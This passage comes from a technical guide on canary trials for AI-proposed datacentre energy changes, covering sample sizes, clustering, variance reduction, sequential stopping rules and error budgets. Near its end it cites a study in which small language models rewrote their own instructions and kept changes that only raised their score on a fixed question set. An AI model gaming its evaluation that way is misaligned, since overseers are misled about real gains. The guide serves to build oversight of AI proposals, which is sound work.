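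**Unequal groups.** Equal groups need the fewest servers in total, but a larger comparison group allows a smaller canary. Comparison servers carry no risk because they stay on the incumbent. With $n_c$ canary servers and $n_0$ comparison servers, the variance of the difference is $\sigma^2(1/n_c+1/n_0)$. With 3,000 comparison servers, 163 canary servers give about the same precision as two groups of 310. No comparison group is large enough to reach that precision with fewer than 155 canary servers, because the canary alone contributes $\sigma^2/n_c$ to the variance.

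### Servers and hours that repeat one another

Servers in one chassis share air, power and often the same kind of work, so a second server adds less information than the first. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two servers in the same chassis. The sum of $m$ readings contains $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

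The factor in brackets is how many times as many servers the trial needs when each chassis is assigned as a whole to one group or the other. For chassis of ten servers with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the unrounded requirement of 309.1 servers per group rises to 588. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) converts observations to clusters by dividing by the average cluster size, which here gives 59 chassis per group.

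Even a small correlation matters when a trial assigns servers in large clusters. With the same correlation of 0.1, a trial that assigns the four-server chassis assumed earlier needs 402 servers per group, while one that assigns whole racks of 40 needs 1,515, or 38 racks. Its two groups would occupy 76 of the constructed fleet's 250 racks, nearly a third.

The analysis needs the same correction. If the operators treat servers in chassis of ten as independent, they underestimate the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{1.9}$, and a test meant to give 5% false alarms gives about 12%. In a simulation of website visits, Zhou and colleagues found that ignoring the correlation between one person's visits when choosing the sample size cut power from 81% to 76% or 68%, depending on where the missing visits came from. Where power fell to 76%, false alarms also rose from 5% to 11%. One of their real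 trials was planned for a week on a tenth of the daily traffic but needed four weeks.

If operators assign servers individually within each chassis, conditions shared within a chassis affect both groups and largely cancel out of the comparison. The trial then needs fewer servers, but warm air from the canary servers can reach the comparison group.

Readings over time repeat one another in the same way. If the correlation between one hour and the next is $\phi$, and it fades in proportion with each further hour, then $T$ hourly readings carry about as much information as

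$$T_{\text{eff}}\approx T\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}$$

independent ones. With $\phi=0.9$, the 168 readings in a week count as about nine. Suppose hourly readings from a cooling plant vary by 4%. Someone who treated all 168 as independent would give the weekly average a standard error of 0.3%, when it is really about 1.3%.

In the server trial, the analysts can easily fix this by reducing each server to a single average and comparing the averages. A trial with 310 canary servers then has 310 canary data points, however often the meters take readings. A plant with only one unit has to rely on well-separated blocks of time. Antoniou and colleagues recommend checking whether readings are independent by calculating the correlation between the series and a delayed copy of itself. Values close to zero suggest independence.

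### Adjusting for each machine's past

Running the trial for longer reduces only the day-to-day variation. In the constructed fleet, $\sigma^2$ is 25. Suppose 20 of this comes from lasting differences between servers, such as chip quality or position in the rack, and 5 from fluctuations that are independent from one three-day period to the next. Extending the trial from three days to 15 shrinks the second part from 5 to 1 but leaves the first at 20, so the number of servers required falls only from 310 to 260.

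The lasting differences are already visible before the trial starts, so analysts can subtract what they predict. Let $Y_i$ be server $i$'s result during the trial, $X_i$ its result on the same measure beforehand, and $\bar X$ the average of $X$ over both groups. The adjusted result is

$$Y_i-\theta\,(X_i-\bar X),\qquad \theta=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{\operatorname{var}(X)}.$$

The variance falls from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two periods.

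For example, suppose the canary servers used 101 units of energy per unit of work before the trial and 98.5 during it, while the comparison servers used 100 both times. The raw saving is 1.5 units. If $\theta$ is 0.8, we would expect the canary servers to use 0.8 units more than the comparison servers without any change, so the adjusted saving is 2.3. Subtracting each server's entire earlier reading, which sets $\theta$ to 1, gives 2.5. A well-chosen $\theta$ gets closer to zero when earlier readings predict later ones poorly, so it avoids the noise that full subtraction can add.

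With three days of earlier data, $r$ is 0.8 in the constructed fleet, and the requirement falls from 310 servers to 112. Fifteen days of earlier data would reduce it to 74. Using old logs improves a trial at no extra cost.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method to online testing under the name CUPED. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, it cut the variance by about 50%, so trials needed half the users or half the time. A 50% cut corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between the earlier data and the outcome. The method only helps when earlier data predicts the outcome, and *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many combinations of experiment and measure lack earlier data or have data unrelated to the outcome. A server that switched to a different workload last week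 may have the same problem.

Estimating a single $\theta$ from all the data can also inflate the standard error when the change affects some units more than others. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance, and recommends a separate $\theta$ for each group. Separate estimates matter most when the canary is much smaller than the comparison group, because the larger group dominates the shared estimate. The earlier readings used in the adjustment must come from before the change, or the adjustment may remove part of the change's effect.

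### How much real servers vary

The 5% in these examples is an assumption, and few operators publish the real figure. The best public evidence on performance comes from CloudLab, a research facility that lends whole servers to scientists. In *Taming Performance Variability*, Maricq, Duplyakin and colleagues report 892,964 measurements of memory, disk and network performance, collected from 835 servers over ten months in 2017 and 2018. They tested only servers nobody else was using and kept the software the same, so nearly all the variation came from the hardware.

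They consider a standard deviation of up to 10% of the average to be normal for hardware. Network bandwidth varied by as little as 0.004%, while disk speed varied by 3.3% on average and up to 9.9%. They then estimated how many runs a researcher would need to find the median to within 1% with 95% confidence. For comparison, the last column shows the result of the formula that Antoniou and colleagues give for data that follow a bell curve.

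| Standard deviation | Runs estimated from the data | Runs by the bell-curve formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 12 | 4 |
| 5.0% | 121 | 97 |
| 8.1% | 670 | 253 |

The gap in the first row means little, because the method never recommends fewer than about ten runs. The gap in the last row is more serious. Of 713 combinations of hardware and test, 710 did not follow a bell curve. Most results were close to the device's top speed, with a long tail of slower ones. The method's run counts are for measuring one quantity, so they can't replace the formula for comparing two groups, but they are a good reason to treat the formula's answer as a minimum.

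A single atypical server can greatly increase the amount of data needed. For one memory test, Maricq and colleagues needed 10 runs on nine similar servers and 58 after adding one outlier. At CloudLab, removing the two to seven least typical servers of a type, about 2% of them, improved consistency the most. Operators of a canary trial could also remove outliers before assigning servers to groups, but they should not exclude servers with poor airflow, because slower fans are most likely to harm them.

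The study recommends medians because outliers barely move them. For an energy trial, the average is still the right main measure because the electricity bill depends on total power use. If the proposal made 5% of servers use far more power, the median would hardly change. With hundreds of servers in each group, the difference between the group averages follows a bell curve fairly closely, even when the power use of individual servers doesn't, unless a few extreme machines dominate.

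Evidence on power is thinner than evidence on speed. Scogland, Azose and colleagues compared the power use of individual machines at eight supercomputer centres. They found that the rules then in force for ranking energy-efficient supercomputers let results vary by up to 20% depending on when people measured, and by another 10–15% because they measured too few machines. Both figures are far larger than the 2% in the constructed trial.

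### What an average hides

Suppose a lower power cap cuts throughput by 40% on 1% of servers and leaves the rest unaffected. Average throughput falls by 0.4%, which is within the 1% margin, but promoting the change would do this to 100 servers in the constructed fleet. A guardrail on average chip temperature can also miss large effects on a few chips, because three chips running 15 °C hotter in a group of 300 raise the average by only 0.15 °C.

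Percentiles describe the tail directly. The 99th percentile of delay is the value that 99% of requests stay below. Pooling all the requests in each group before calculating it can mislead, as Zhang, Meisner and colleagues found in *Treadmill*. They sent requests to one server from four machines, and most of the slowest requests came from the one machine in a different rack. The pooled percentile therefore mainly measured that machine's network connection. They recommend calculating the percentile for each machine first and then combining the results.

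In a canary trial, each server contributes one number, its own 99th percentile, and the same sample-size formula applies. These percentiles vary more than averages do. If their standard deviation is 15% and the margin is 3%, the trial needs 310 servers per group, or 1,237 if the standard deviation is 30%.

Measuring for longer may not help. In the *Treadmill* tests, the 99th percentile settled to a steady value during each run, but that value changed after a restart and could be up to 67% away from the average of the runs. It changed because the system assigned memory, threads and connections differently each time it started. A canary server that runs for two weeks without a restart may therefore provide only one sample of these values, so adding servers or restarting several times helps more than adding days.

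Averaging the servers' percentiles can hide one very slow server, so operators also need to look at the worst units. It is fairer to fix a limit beforehand, such as 80 °C, and compare the share of servers that exceed it than to compare the hottest chip in each group, because a larger group is more likely to contain an extreme one. If chip temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the hottest of 3,000 comparison servers will typically be about 3.5 °C hotter than the hottest of 163 canary servers, even if the proposal has no effect.

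Even this comparison is weak for rare faults. If none of 310 canary servers shuts down, the true share that would shut down could still be almost 1% at 95% confidence, or about 96 servers in the fleet.

### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of safety

A small trial can easily miss real harm, so the written rule requires each guardrail to stay within a margin. The table compares the sample-size calculations for the two tests of the constructed throughput guardrail, both at a one-sided 5% level.

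| Servers per group | 2% loss passes as "no significant loss" | 2% loss passes the 1% margin test | Harmless change passes the 1% margin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 59% | 0.9% | 17% |
| 100 | 12% | 0.1% | 41% |
| 310 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 80% |

With 25 servers per group, a significance test would more often than not find "no significant loss" for a change that reduces throughput by twice the permitted amount. The margin test almost never passes such a change, but it also rejects most harmless ones. Rejecting a proposal for lack of data is reasonable because the fleet can keep running on the incumbent.

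Spotify uses both tests. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, it requires every guardrail to pass its margin and blocks a change if any measure is significantly worse. The second condition is debatable for a power cap. A large trial might measure a throughput loss of 0.4%, with an interval from 0.1% to 0.7%. That loss is statistically significant, but it is within the limit the operators agreed to accept in exchange for saving energy, so blocking the change would in effect lower the margin to zero after they had set it.

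Whether a trial is labelled a non-inferiority or a superiority test can also distort how people read the result. Dunn and colleagues compare two trials that replaced an established group of HIV drugs with raltegravir. In the trial planned as a non-inferiority test, raltegravir did 1.8 percentage points better, with an interval from −4.7 to 8.3, and the researchers concluded that it was an acceptable alternative. In the trial planned as a superiority test, its lead was slightly larger, at 4.2 points with an interval from −2.4 to 10.7, but those researchers concluded that there was no advantage in switching.

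Dunn and colleagues prefer that researchers report the interval and give the margin much less weight. That is good advice for a published study, because its readers have different needs. A canary trial ends in a yes-or-no decision, so it needs a margin fixed in advance. But the record should also include the interval, because "loss below 0.3%" is more useful to the next engineer than "passed the 1% test".

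A guardrail can also pass because the proposal was never fully applied. If a fifth of the canary servers don't apply the new cap, a real throughput loss of 1.2% will appear as about 1%. The daily check of the canary's settings should catch this.

### The same numbers in a Bayesian analysis

A confidence interval doesn't give the probability that the saving exceeds 1%, which is what most operators want to know. A Bayesian analysis does, but it needs a prior, a statement of how likely different savings were before the trial. If the prior is a bell curve with average $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, and the trial measures $x$ with standard error $s$, the updated estimate is

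$$\mu=\frac{\mu_0/s_0^2+x/s^2}{1/s_0^2+1/s^2},$$

with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1/s_0^2+1/s^2}$. The more precise source gets more weight.

The original constructed trial, with 100 servers per group, measured a saving of 2% with a standard error of 0.71 points. Three different priors lead to these results:

| Prior | Updated estimate | Probability of a saving above zero | Probability of a saving above 1% |
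|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: all savings equally likely | 2.0% | 99.8% | 92% |
| Past proposals: average 0.5%, standard deviation 1 point | 1.5% | 99.5% | 81% |
| The AI system's forecast: 2%, standard deviation 0.8 points | 2.0% | Over 99.9% | 97% |

With a flat prior, a rule to promote when the probability of a worthwhile saving exceeds 95% is the same as a one-sided 5% test against the 1% minimum, and the proposal fails. It passes only if the operators count the AI system's forecast as evidence. That forecast shouldn't be used as the prior, because the trial exists to check it and a forecast chosen as the highest of many is probably too high. Measured results from similar proposals are a better source for the prior, if there are enough of them.

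The Bayesian version also makes guardrail results easier to interpret. For the small trial described earlier, with a throughput loss of 0.6% and a 95% interval from −0.9% to 2.1%, a flat prior gives a 30% chance that the loss exceeds the 1% margin, and few operators would promote a change at that level of risk.

Bayesian methods are attractive when a trial can't reach the usual sample size. *A Bayesian framework to evaluate non-inferiority in randomized controlled trials* addresses uncommon medical conditions, where there may never be enough patients. A company with 60 servers is in a similar position. The company can still report, for example, a 70% probability that a change is worthwhile and decide whether that is enough. But with so little data, the prior strongly influences the result, so the operators should record the prior alongside the margins in the trial record before the first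 measurement.

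## Watching the trial and stopping it early

The sample-size calculations assume operators analyse the data once, at the end. But a trial that runs hardware hotter needs watching from the first minute, and operators can end it early in two ways. An abort limit stops the trial as soon as a physical quantity, such as chip temperature, reaches a fixed value. A statistical stopping rule ends it when a gradual difference between the canary and the comparison group becomes too large to attribute to chance.

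### Abort limits

In the constructed trial, the monitor aborts if any canary chip averages 85 °C over ten seconds. This limit does not depend on the comparison group, because heat damages a chip whatever the temperature of other chips. If a cooling unit fails and the whole room overheats, both groups warm up together, so a statistical comparison would show no difference, but the abort limit would still stop the trial. Detecting a 2% loss of throughput does require a comparison, because no single server looks faulty.

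*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of check that Meta uses on every code and configuration change that enters production. Engineers can set fixed bounds, such as processor use below 90%, or compare the changed machines with unchanged ones. Fixed bounds work for large faults in steady measurements, but comparisons work better for faults that develop slowly, because daily and weekly cycles affect both groups of machines.

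An abort limit triggers without a statistical test, but operators need statistics to choose it. Over 14 days, 100 canary servers produce about 12 million readings, each a ten-second average. If a healthy server crossed the limit by chance once in ten million independent readings, the trial would still have a 70% chance of a false abort. Operators can check a limit for false aborts by replaying old logs against it. Meta's engineers can replay 30 days of records, covering ordinary days and known incidents, before they change a check. Along with other improvements, this helped cut the company's false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. That drop doesn't show whether the checks also missed more real faults, as looser limits usually do.

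The monitor itself can fail. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a canary design for AI agents that control physical machines, warns that simple software could leave the trial version running after the canary program crashes. Its own software restores the previous version before reporting the crash. For a similar reason, the constructed trial aborts after five minutes without temperature readings.

A monitor reacts only once harm is visible, so the canary still has to be small. *FIRE* (2026) describes a system for experiments connected to live production. It combines monitors with isolation and a limit on which machines an experiment can reach. Faults still occurred with all three in place, but they placed no recorded burden on production resources. The published totals cover the three measures together, so they can't show how much the monitors contributed.

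### What repeated testing does

A 5% test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if operators run it once. Each further test gives random variation another chance to cross the threshold. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly the false-alarm rate rises with repeated testing when there is no real difference.

| Equally spaced looks at a 5% test | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
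| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports their results for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks. For ten looks, the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* cites nearly 20% from McPherson's later work.

The chance of a false alarm keeps rising with more looks, though more slowly than the number of looks because each look reuses the earlier data. About half of these false alarms show a saving. Operators who looked ten times and promoted at the first significant saving would promote about 10% of useless proposals, instead of 2.5% with a single look.

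### A few planned looks

Group-sequential designs fix the number of looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each look than a single-look test would. The simplest version uses the same threshold every time. McPherson found that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

The O'Brien–Fleming rule is strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. With five looks, the measured difference at look $k$ must exceed $2.077\sqrt{5/k}$ standard errors:

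| Look | Share of the data | Standard errors needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.64 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.28 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.68 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.32 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.08 |

These limits allow a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. A single test at that rate would need 2.00 standard errors, so allowing early stops raises the threshold at the final look very little. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) tested the rule in sets of 200,000 simulated experiments where nothing had changed. The highest false-alarm rate was 4.6%, compared with 14.2% when stopping at the first ordinary significant result.

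*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta adapted group-sequential testing to trials with a firm deadline. Each day, the method calculates how likely the final result is to pass. The team launches the change early if that probability is high enough and abandons it if the probability is low enough. Otherwise the trial runs to its deadline and faces the ordinary test. On about 2,000 past experiments, this reduced the average length from 14 days to 8, although an undecided trial could run for 17 days. The paper uses a false-positive rate of 10%, which is looser than the constructed fleet's rule.

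They also correct for repeated measurements of the same units. If $R_{ij}$ is the correlation between day $i$ and day $j$, then $t$ days are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}(t)=\frac{t^2}{\sum_{i,j\le t}R_{ij}}$$

independent days. This correction matters even more for servers. In the constructed fleet, a server's single-day reading has a variance of 35, of which 20 comes from lasting differences between servers. Any two days therefore have a correlation of 0.57, and 14 days are worth only 1.7 independent ones. Analysts who treated the days as independent would calculate a standard error almost three times too small. Adjusting for earlier readings removes most of the problem.

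Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, object that group-sequential designs are too rigid because they tie each look to a planned amount of data, when engineers usually want to look at set times, and don't allow the trial to continue past the last look. The second restriction helps in a canary trial, because a firm end date stops people from extending the trial until they get the answer they want. But harm needs to be detected sooner than a few planned looks allow.

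### Testing after every reading

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a decision after every reading. The operators choose two possible values for the quantity and track how much better one explains the data than the other. For the throughput guardrail, they could choose a loss of 1%, which is the margin, and a loss of 2%. Call these $m_0$ and $m_1$. If daily readings $x_n$ follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, the ratio starts at $\Lambda_0=1$ and changes with each reading:

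$$\Lambda_n=\Lambda_{n-1}\exp\left[\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x_n-\frac{m_0+m_1}{2}\right)\right].$$

A reading above 1.5% raises the ratio, and a reading below 1.5% lowers it. Suppose each group has 100 servers, and the operators have subtracted the gap between the groups in the months before the trial. If each server's throughput fluctuates from day to day with a variance of 15, the daily gap has a variance of $2\times15/100=0.30$. These readings are constructed:

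| Day | Measured loss | Ratio multiplied by | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.7 | 28.0 |

The operators stop when the ratio reaches 20, which happens on day 4. This threshold limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however often they check. If the true loss is exactly 1%, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 after every reading, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't borrow has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. Jean Ville published the general form of this result in 1939. If the true loss is below 1%, a false alarm is even less likely.

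Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the experimenter stops and accepts the smaller value. A canary trial can omit this limit because it will continue to its planned end regardless. A true loss of 5% would almost certainly stop the constructed trial on the first day. A true loss of 1.2% probably never would, because the ratio tends to fall whenever the true loss is below 1.5%, so the final analysis has to assess losses that small.

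Choosing a single value for $m_1$ is awkward when the size of the harm is unknown. Later methods average the ratio over many possible values, and the same gambling argument still applies. Statisticians call these tests anytime-valid because the limit on their false-alarm rate holds however often people inspect the data. If we test every possible effect size this way and keep the values that aren't rejected, we get a confidence sequence. It has one interval for each moment, and there is a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the real value.

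**The price in data.** A confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval. One common version, which Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, use for each group, extends

$$\sqrt{\left(1+\frac1k\right)\ln\frac{1+k}{\alpha^2}}$$

standard errors either side of the estimate. Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate, and $k$ is the amount of data multiplied by a constant that the analyst chooses before the trial. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the lowest possible value is about 3.0, at $k\approx8$, while an ordinary interval extends 1.96. To get an interval of the same width, operators need about $(3.03/1.96)^2\approx2.4$ times as much data. The 25-day switchback trial on the constructed cooling plant would take 60 days.

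The constant sets the sample size at which the sequence is most efficient. At a tenth of that size the sequence extends 3.8 standard errors, but at ten times that size it extends only 3.2. Tuning the constant for early data therefore helps to detect harm sooner and makes the sequence only slightly wider later on.

Perini and colleagues argue that anytime-valid tests are too cautious for a trial with a deadline, because they reserve some of the permitted errors for looks at the data after the trial has ended. They leave a direct comparison to future work, so their results don't show how much time Meta's method would save over these tests.

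### Netflix's canary method

Netflix moved to anytime-valid tests because its engineers kept misusing ordinary ones. Its earlier canary tool, Kayenta, used tests such as the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of readings from two groups. That test's false-alarm rate holds only if the test is run once. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that engineers ran the tests repeatedly to catch faults sooner.

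Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 trials in which both groups had identical distributions, testing after every new pair of readings, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, Mann–Whitney and Kolmogorov–Smirnov, gave false alarms in 57 and 64 trials respectively. The researchers' sequential test gave none. A test at the 5% level could be expected to give up to five, so the result also shows that their method is cautious.

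One of Netflix's main measures is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The method compares whole distributions because a new version could lengthen the longest waits without changing the average delay.

For each group, the method estimates the share of delays that fall below every possible value, such as 500 milliseconds or two seconds. It then draws a band around each curve that allows for continuous inspection. Engineers can set it to look for any difference or only for longer delays. In the second case, the test ends in one of two ways:

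- It reports a fault as soon as the bands show, at any point on the curve, that a smaller share of the new version's delays falls below that value.
- It passes the new version once the bands show that no such gap anywhere on the curve can be as large as a tolerance set in advance.

Without the tolerance, a test of two identical versions would usually run forever. The tolerance also lets engineers calculate the most data a trial could need. At a 5% error rate and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the published formulas give about 3,500 readings per group for a single analysis and 13,000 for continuous watching. Continuous watching thus requires 3.7 times as much data as a single analysis when comparing whole distributions, but 2.4 times as much when comparing averages.

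Netflix can collect that many readings very quickly, but a hardware trial often can't. With one energy figure from each of 310 servers per group, the band for the difference would extend about 32 percentage points on either side, so the method would miss almost any realistic change. It is better suited to the delays of individual requests, as long as the analysis accounts for requests that share a server.

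Lindon and colleagues report two real cases. In one, a new version of the Netflix application increased the delay before playback, and the sequential $p$-value fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the 99% intervals for the increase were 11 to 255 milliseconds at the median and 51 to 635 milliseconds at the 75th percentile. The engineers knew quickly that the delay had increased, but they needed more data to learn by how much.

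In the other case, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. Failed attempts produced no delay to measure, so the test used the time between successful starts and detected the fault in 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the old approach would have taken 30 minutes or longer in both cases. The company chose to publish these two successes, so they don't show how often the method misses a fault.

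### Counting errors

The test on times between events assumes a steady rate, which is reasonable for a trial lasting seconds, but over two weeks the failure rate in a server fleet changes with the workload. Lindon and Malek avoid this problem by considering only which group each event comes from, not when it happens. If the two groups are the same size and equally reliable, the next failure is equally likely to come from either, whether the fleet is busy or quiet.

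After $a$ failures in the canary and $b$ in the comparison group, with $n=a+b$, their formula gives the odds in favour of a real difference as

$$O_n=\frac{2^n\,a!\,b!}{(n+1)!}.$$

This version treats every possible split between the groups as equally likely before the trial. The operators stop when the odds reach 20, which again limits false alarms to 5%. Suppose the first two failed jobs in the constructed fleet occur in the canary, the third in the comparison group and the next nine in the canary.

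| Failed jobs | In the canary | In the comparison group | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 15.5 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 26.3 |

The trial stops at the twelfth failed job. An ordinary 5% test, repeated after each failure, would have stopped it at the ninth, but with less protection against false alarms.

At Netflix, this method took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The same test can check that a trial is recording data properly. If two equal groups should send the same number of log entries and one sends noticeably fewer, the logs are incomplete and the comparison may be biased.

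Failures with a common cause, such as a tripped breaker that takes down a rack of 40 servers, should count as one event. Counting all 40 separately would push the odds past 20 at once. Work on grouped data is recent. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026), by an author at Netflix, develops confidence sequences for units that vary together, as servers in a rack do.

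Some failures take time to appear. A program with a memory leak slowly uses up memory until it crashes, which may take minutes on one device and hours on another. Lindon and Kallus estimate how many devices would have crashed by each moment if all had run the new version, and how many if all had run the old one. In a real canary trial with devices split equally between versions, these estimates showed an increase in crashes almost immediately. But no stopping rule can detect a failure that hasn't happened yet, such as one that takes years of heat to cause.

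### Stopping for harm and waiting for gains

Operators should be able to stop a trial early to roll back a change, but not to promote it. In the constructed fleet, they can roll back at any time if there is good evidence of harm, but they must wait the full 14 days before promoting.

| Evidence | When operators act on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement crosses an abort limit | At once | Abort |
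| A sequential test shows a guardrail loss beyond its margin | After any reading | Roll back |
| The saving exceeds 1% and every guardrail passes | Only on day 14 | Promote |

Trials stopped early for a gain overestimate it, which is one reason to wait. Suppose the real saving is 2%, and the standard error is 1 point halfway through and 0.71 at the end. To pass the written rule at the halfway point, the measured saving must be at least 2.96%. Only 17% of trials would reach that, and their average measured saving would be 3.5%. Trials that pass at the end also overestimate the saving, but by less, averaging 2.8%. Perini and colleagues recommend correcting the estimate after an early stop, for example by shrinking it towards zero.

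Physical effects also arrive at different speeds. In the constructed proposal, the slower fans and lower cap save 20 watts per server immediately, but extra leakage adds back 10 watts as the chips and the room warm up. In the first minutes, the saving therefore looks like 4% when it is really 2%. Stopping a trial before it has run through a weekend also leaves weekend conditions untested.

Better statistics don't solve this problem. Lindon and Kallus simulated a trial with 500 units in which a change brought rewards sooner but made them smaller and less frequent. The change looked better at first, but the old version later overtook it. Their intervals correctly described the difference up to each moment but couldn't predict the reversal. Lindon and Kallus warn against naming a winner early when conditions may change, and suggest watching until every unit has completed a period set in advance.

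Watching for harm doesn't increase false promotions, because an early stop can only turn a possible promotion into a rollback. The final test can therefore keep its full 2.5% error rate. Watching does add a small risk that a false alarm will roll back a good proposal. With three guardrails, raising the threshold for each from 20 to 60 keeps the combined risk below 5%.

Meta's rule is easier to undermine because it allows early launches. If engineers ignore a signal to abandon a change and keep collecting data, the change gets extra chances to pass, and the false-positive rate is no longer controlled. Engineers often hesitate to abandon a change, so Perini and colleagues want software to carry out the decision automatically. *AgentX* (2026), which describes AI agents that run experiments on recommendation systems, blocks a change after severe deterioration but refers moderate warnings to people.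 In a hardware trial, the software should restore the incumbent setting first in both cases, since people can investigate a moderate warning just as well after the canary is rolled back.

Waiting delays good proposals. In the constructed fleet, promoting a week earlier would save at most 100 kilowatts for 168 hours, or about 17 megawatt-hours. That is about 2% of the proposal's first-year savings.

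## When the AI system keeps sending proposals

An AI system can send a new proposal every day, and a large fleet can test several at once. The written rule for a single trial limits the chance that the trial ends in a false promotion. Over a hundred trials, false promotions accumulate, and so can the small losses that each guardrail allows.

### Many trials at an ordinary error rate

Suppose the constructed fleet receives 100 proposals, of which 10 save 2% and 90 have no effect. The operators test only whether each saving is above zero, with 78 servers in each group, so the trials have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, they promote 8 of the good proposals and 4.5 of the useless ones. Of these 12.5 promotions, 36% are false, even if the operators run every trial correctly.

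If a share $\pi$ of the proposals is good, the false share of promotions is about

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\alpha}{(1-\pi)\,\alpha+\pi P},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate and $P$ is the power. The table assumes 80% power throughout.

| Good proposals | False share with a 5% false-positive rate | False share with a 0.5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 36% | 5% |
| 1% | 86% | 38% |

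Keeping statistical power at 80% with a 0.5% false positive rate takes 146 servers per group instead of 78. A false positive rate that worked last year may be too high this year. An AI system can find several real improvements on badly tuned equipment, but good proposals become rarer as the settings approach their best values. False positives then make up a larger share of the proposals that pass, even though the tests haven't changed.

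Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, simulated 1,000 tests at the 5% level. When 1% of the effects were real, about 65% of the discoveries were false. This is lower than the table's 86% because nearly all the useless changes in the simulation were slightly harmful, so they passed less often than neutral ones would.

Requiring a minimum worthwhile improvement protects well against mistaken promotions. With 310 servers per group and the 1% minimum, a proposal that saves nothing would pass only about two trials in 100,000. One that really saves 0.9% would pass about 3% of the time, but promoting it by mistake does little harm. The 36% figure applies to operators who promote any saving that is significantly above zero.

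Operators do much worse when they promote whatever scores higher without a test. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied small language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep any change that raises their score on the same 40 questions. When no large improvement was available, the models kept 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes brought no gain on 120 new questions, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. In another experiment, where the proposals included one real improvement, 30–42% of the changes the models kept were false improvements.

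A betting test like those used to watch for harm within a trial kept only the real improvement. But when the available gain was only about 18 points, the test captured 14, while the simple rule captured all 18. These results come from five runs per setting. The test also limits the risk for each change separately, so the risk over a whole run still grows.

### An error budget for the whole sequence

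Operators can instead fix one error budget for all the trials they will ever run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose this for AI systems that modify themselves. If the false-positive rate allowed in trial $k$ is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)},$$

the rates add up to no more than $\delta$ however many trials follow. The chance of ever making a false promotion is therefore at most $\delta$. The table uses a budget of 5% and a real saving of 2%, tested against zero in the constructed fleet.

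| Trial | False-positive rate allowed | Servers per group for 80% power | Power with only 99 servers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 99 | 80% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 217 | 31% |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 346 | 5% |

If the trials stay the same size, the operators will soon reject nearly every good proposal. Larger trials solve this, and the increase is moderate, since the hundredth trial needs 3.5 times as many servers as the first. Operators who know they will run at most 100 trials can allow 0.05% in each one, which takes 214 servers per group in every trial.

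The budget works only if the operators count every trial. Wu and colleagues reserve each trial's share before any data arrive, and failed or interrupted trials use up their share too. Restarting the software must not reset the count. In their simulations of a program that calculates integrals, a simpler policy kept every change that did better on eight sample problems. At one accuracy setting, this policy accepted at least one useless change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

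For an energy setting that operators can easily reverse, it may be too strict to guard against even one false promotion. They could instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of promotions that are false. "Online" versions of this method decide on each proposal as its trial ends, without knowing how many more will come. One of them, LORD++, chooses the rates so that

$$\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots+\alpha_t}{\max(R_t,1)}\le 5\%,$$

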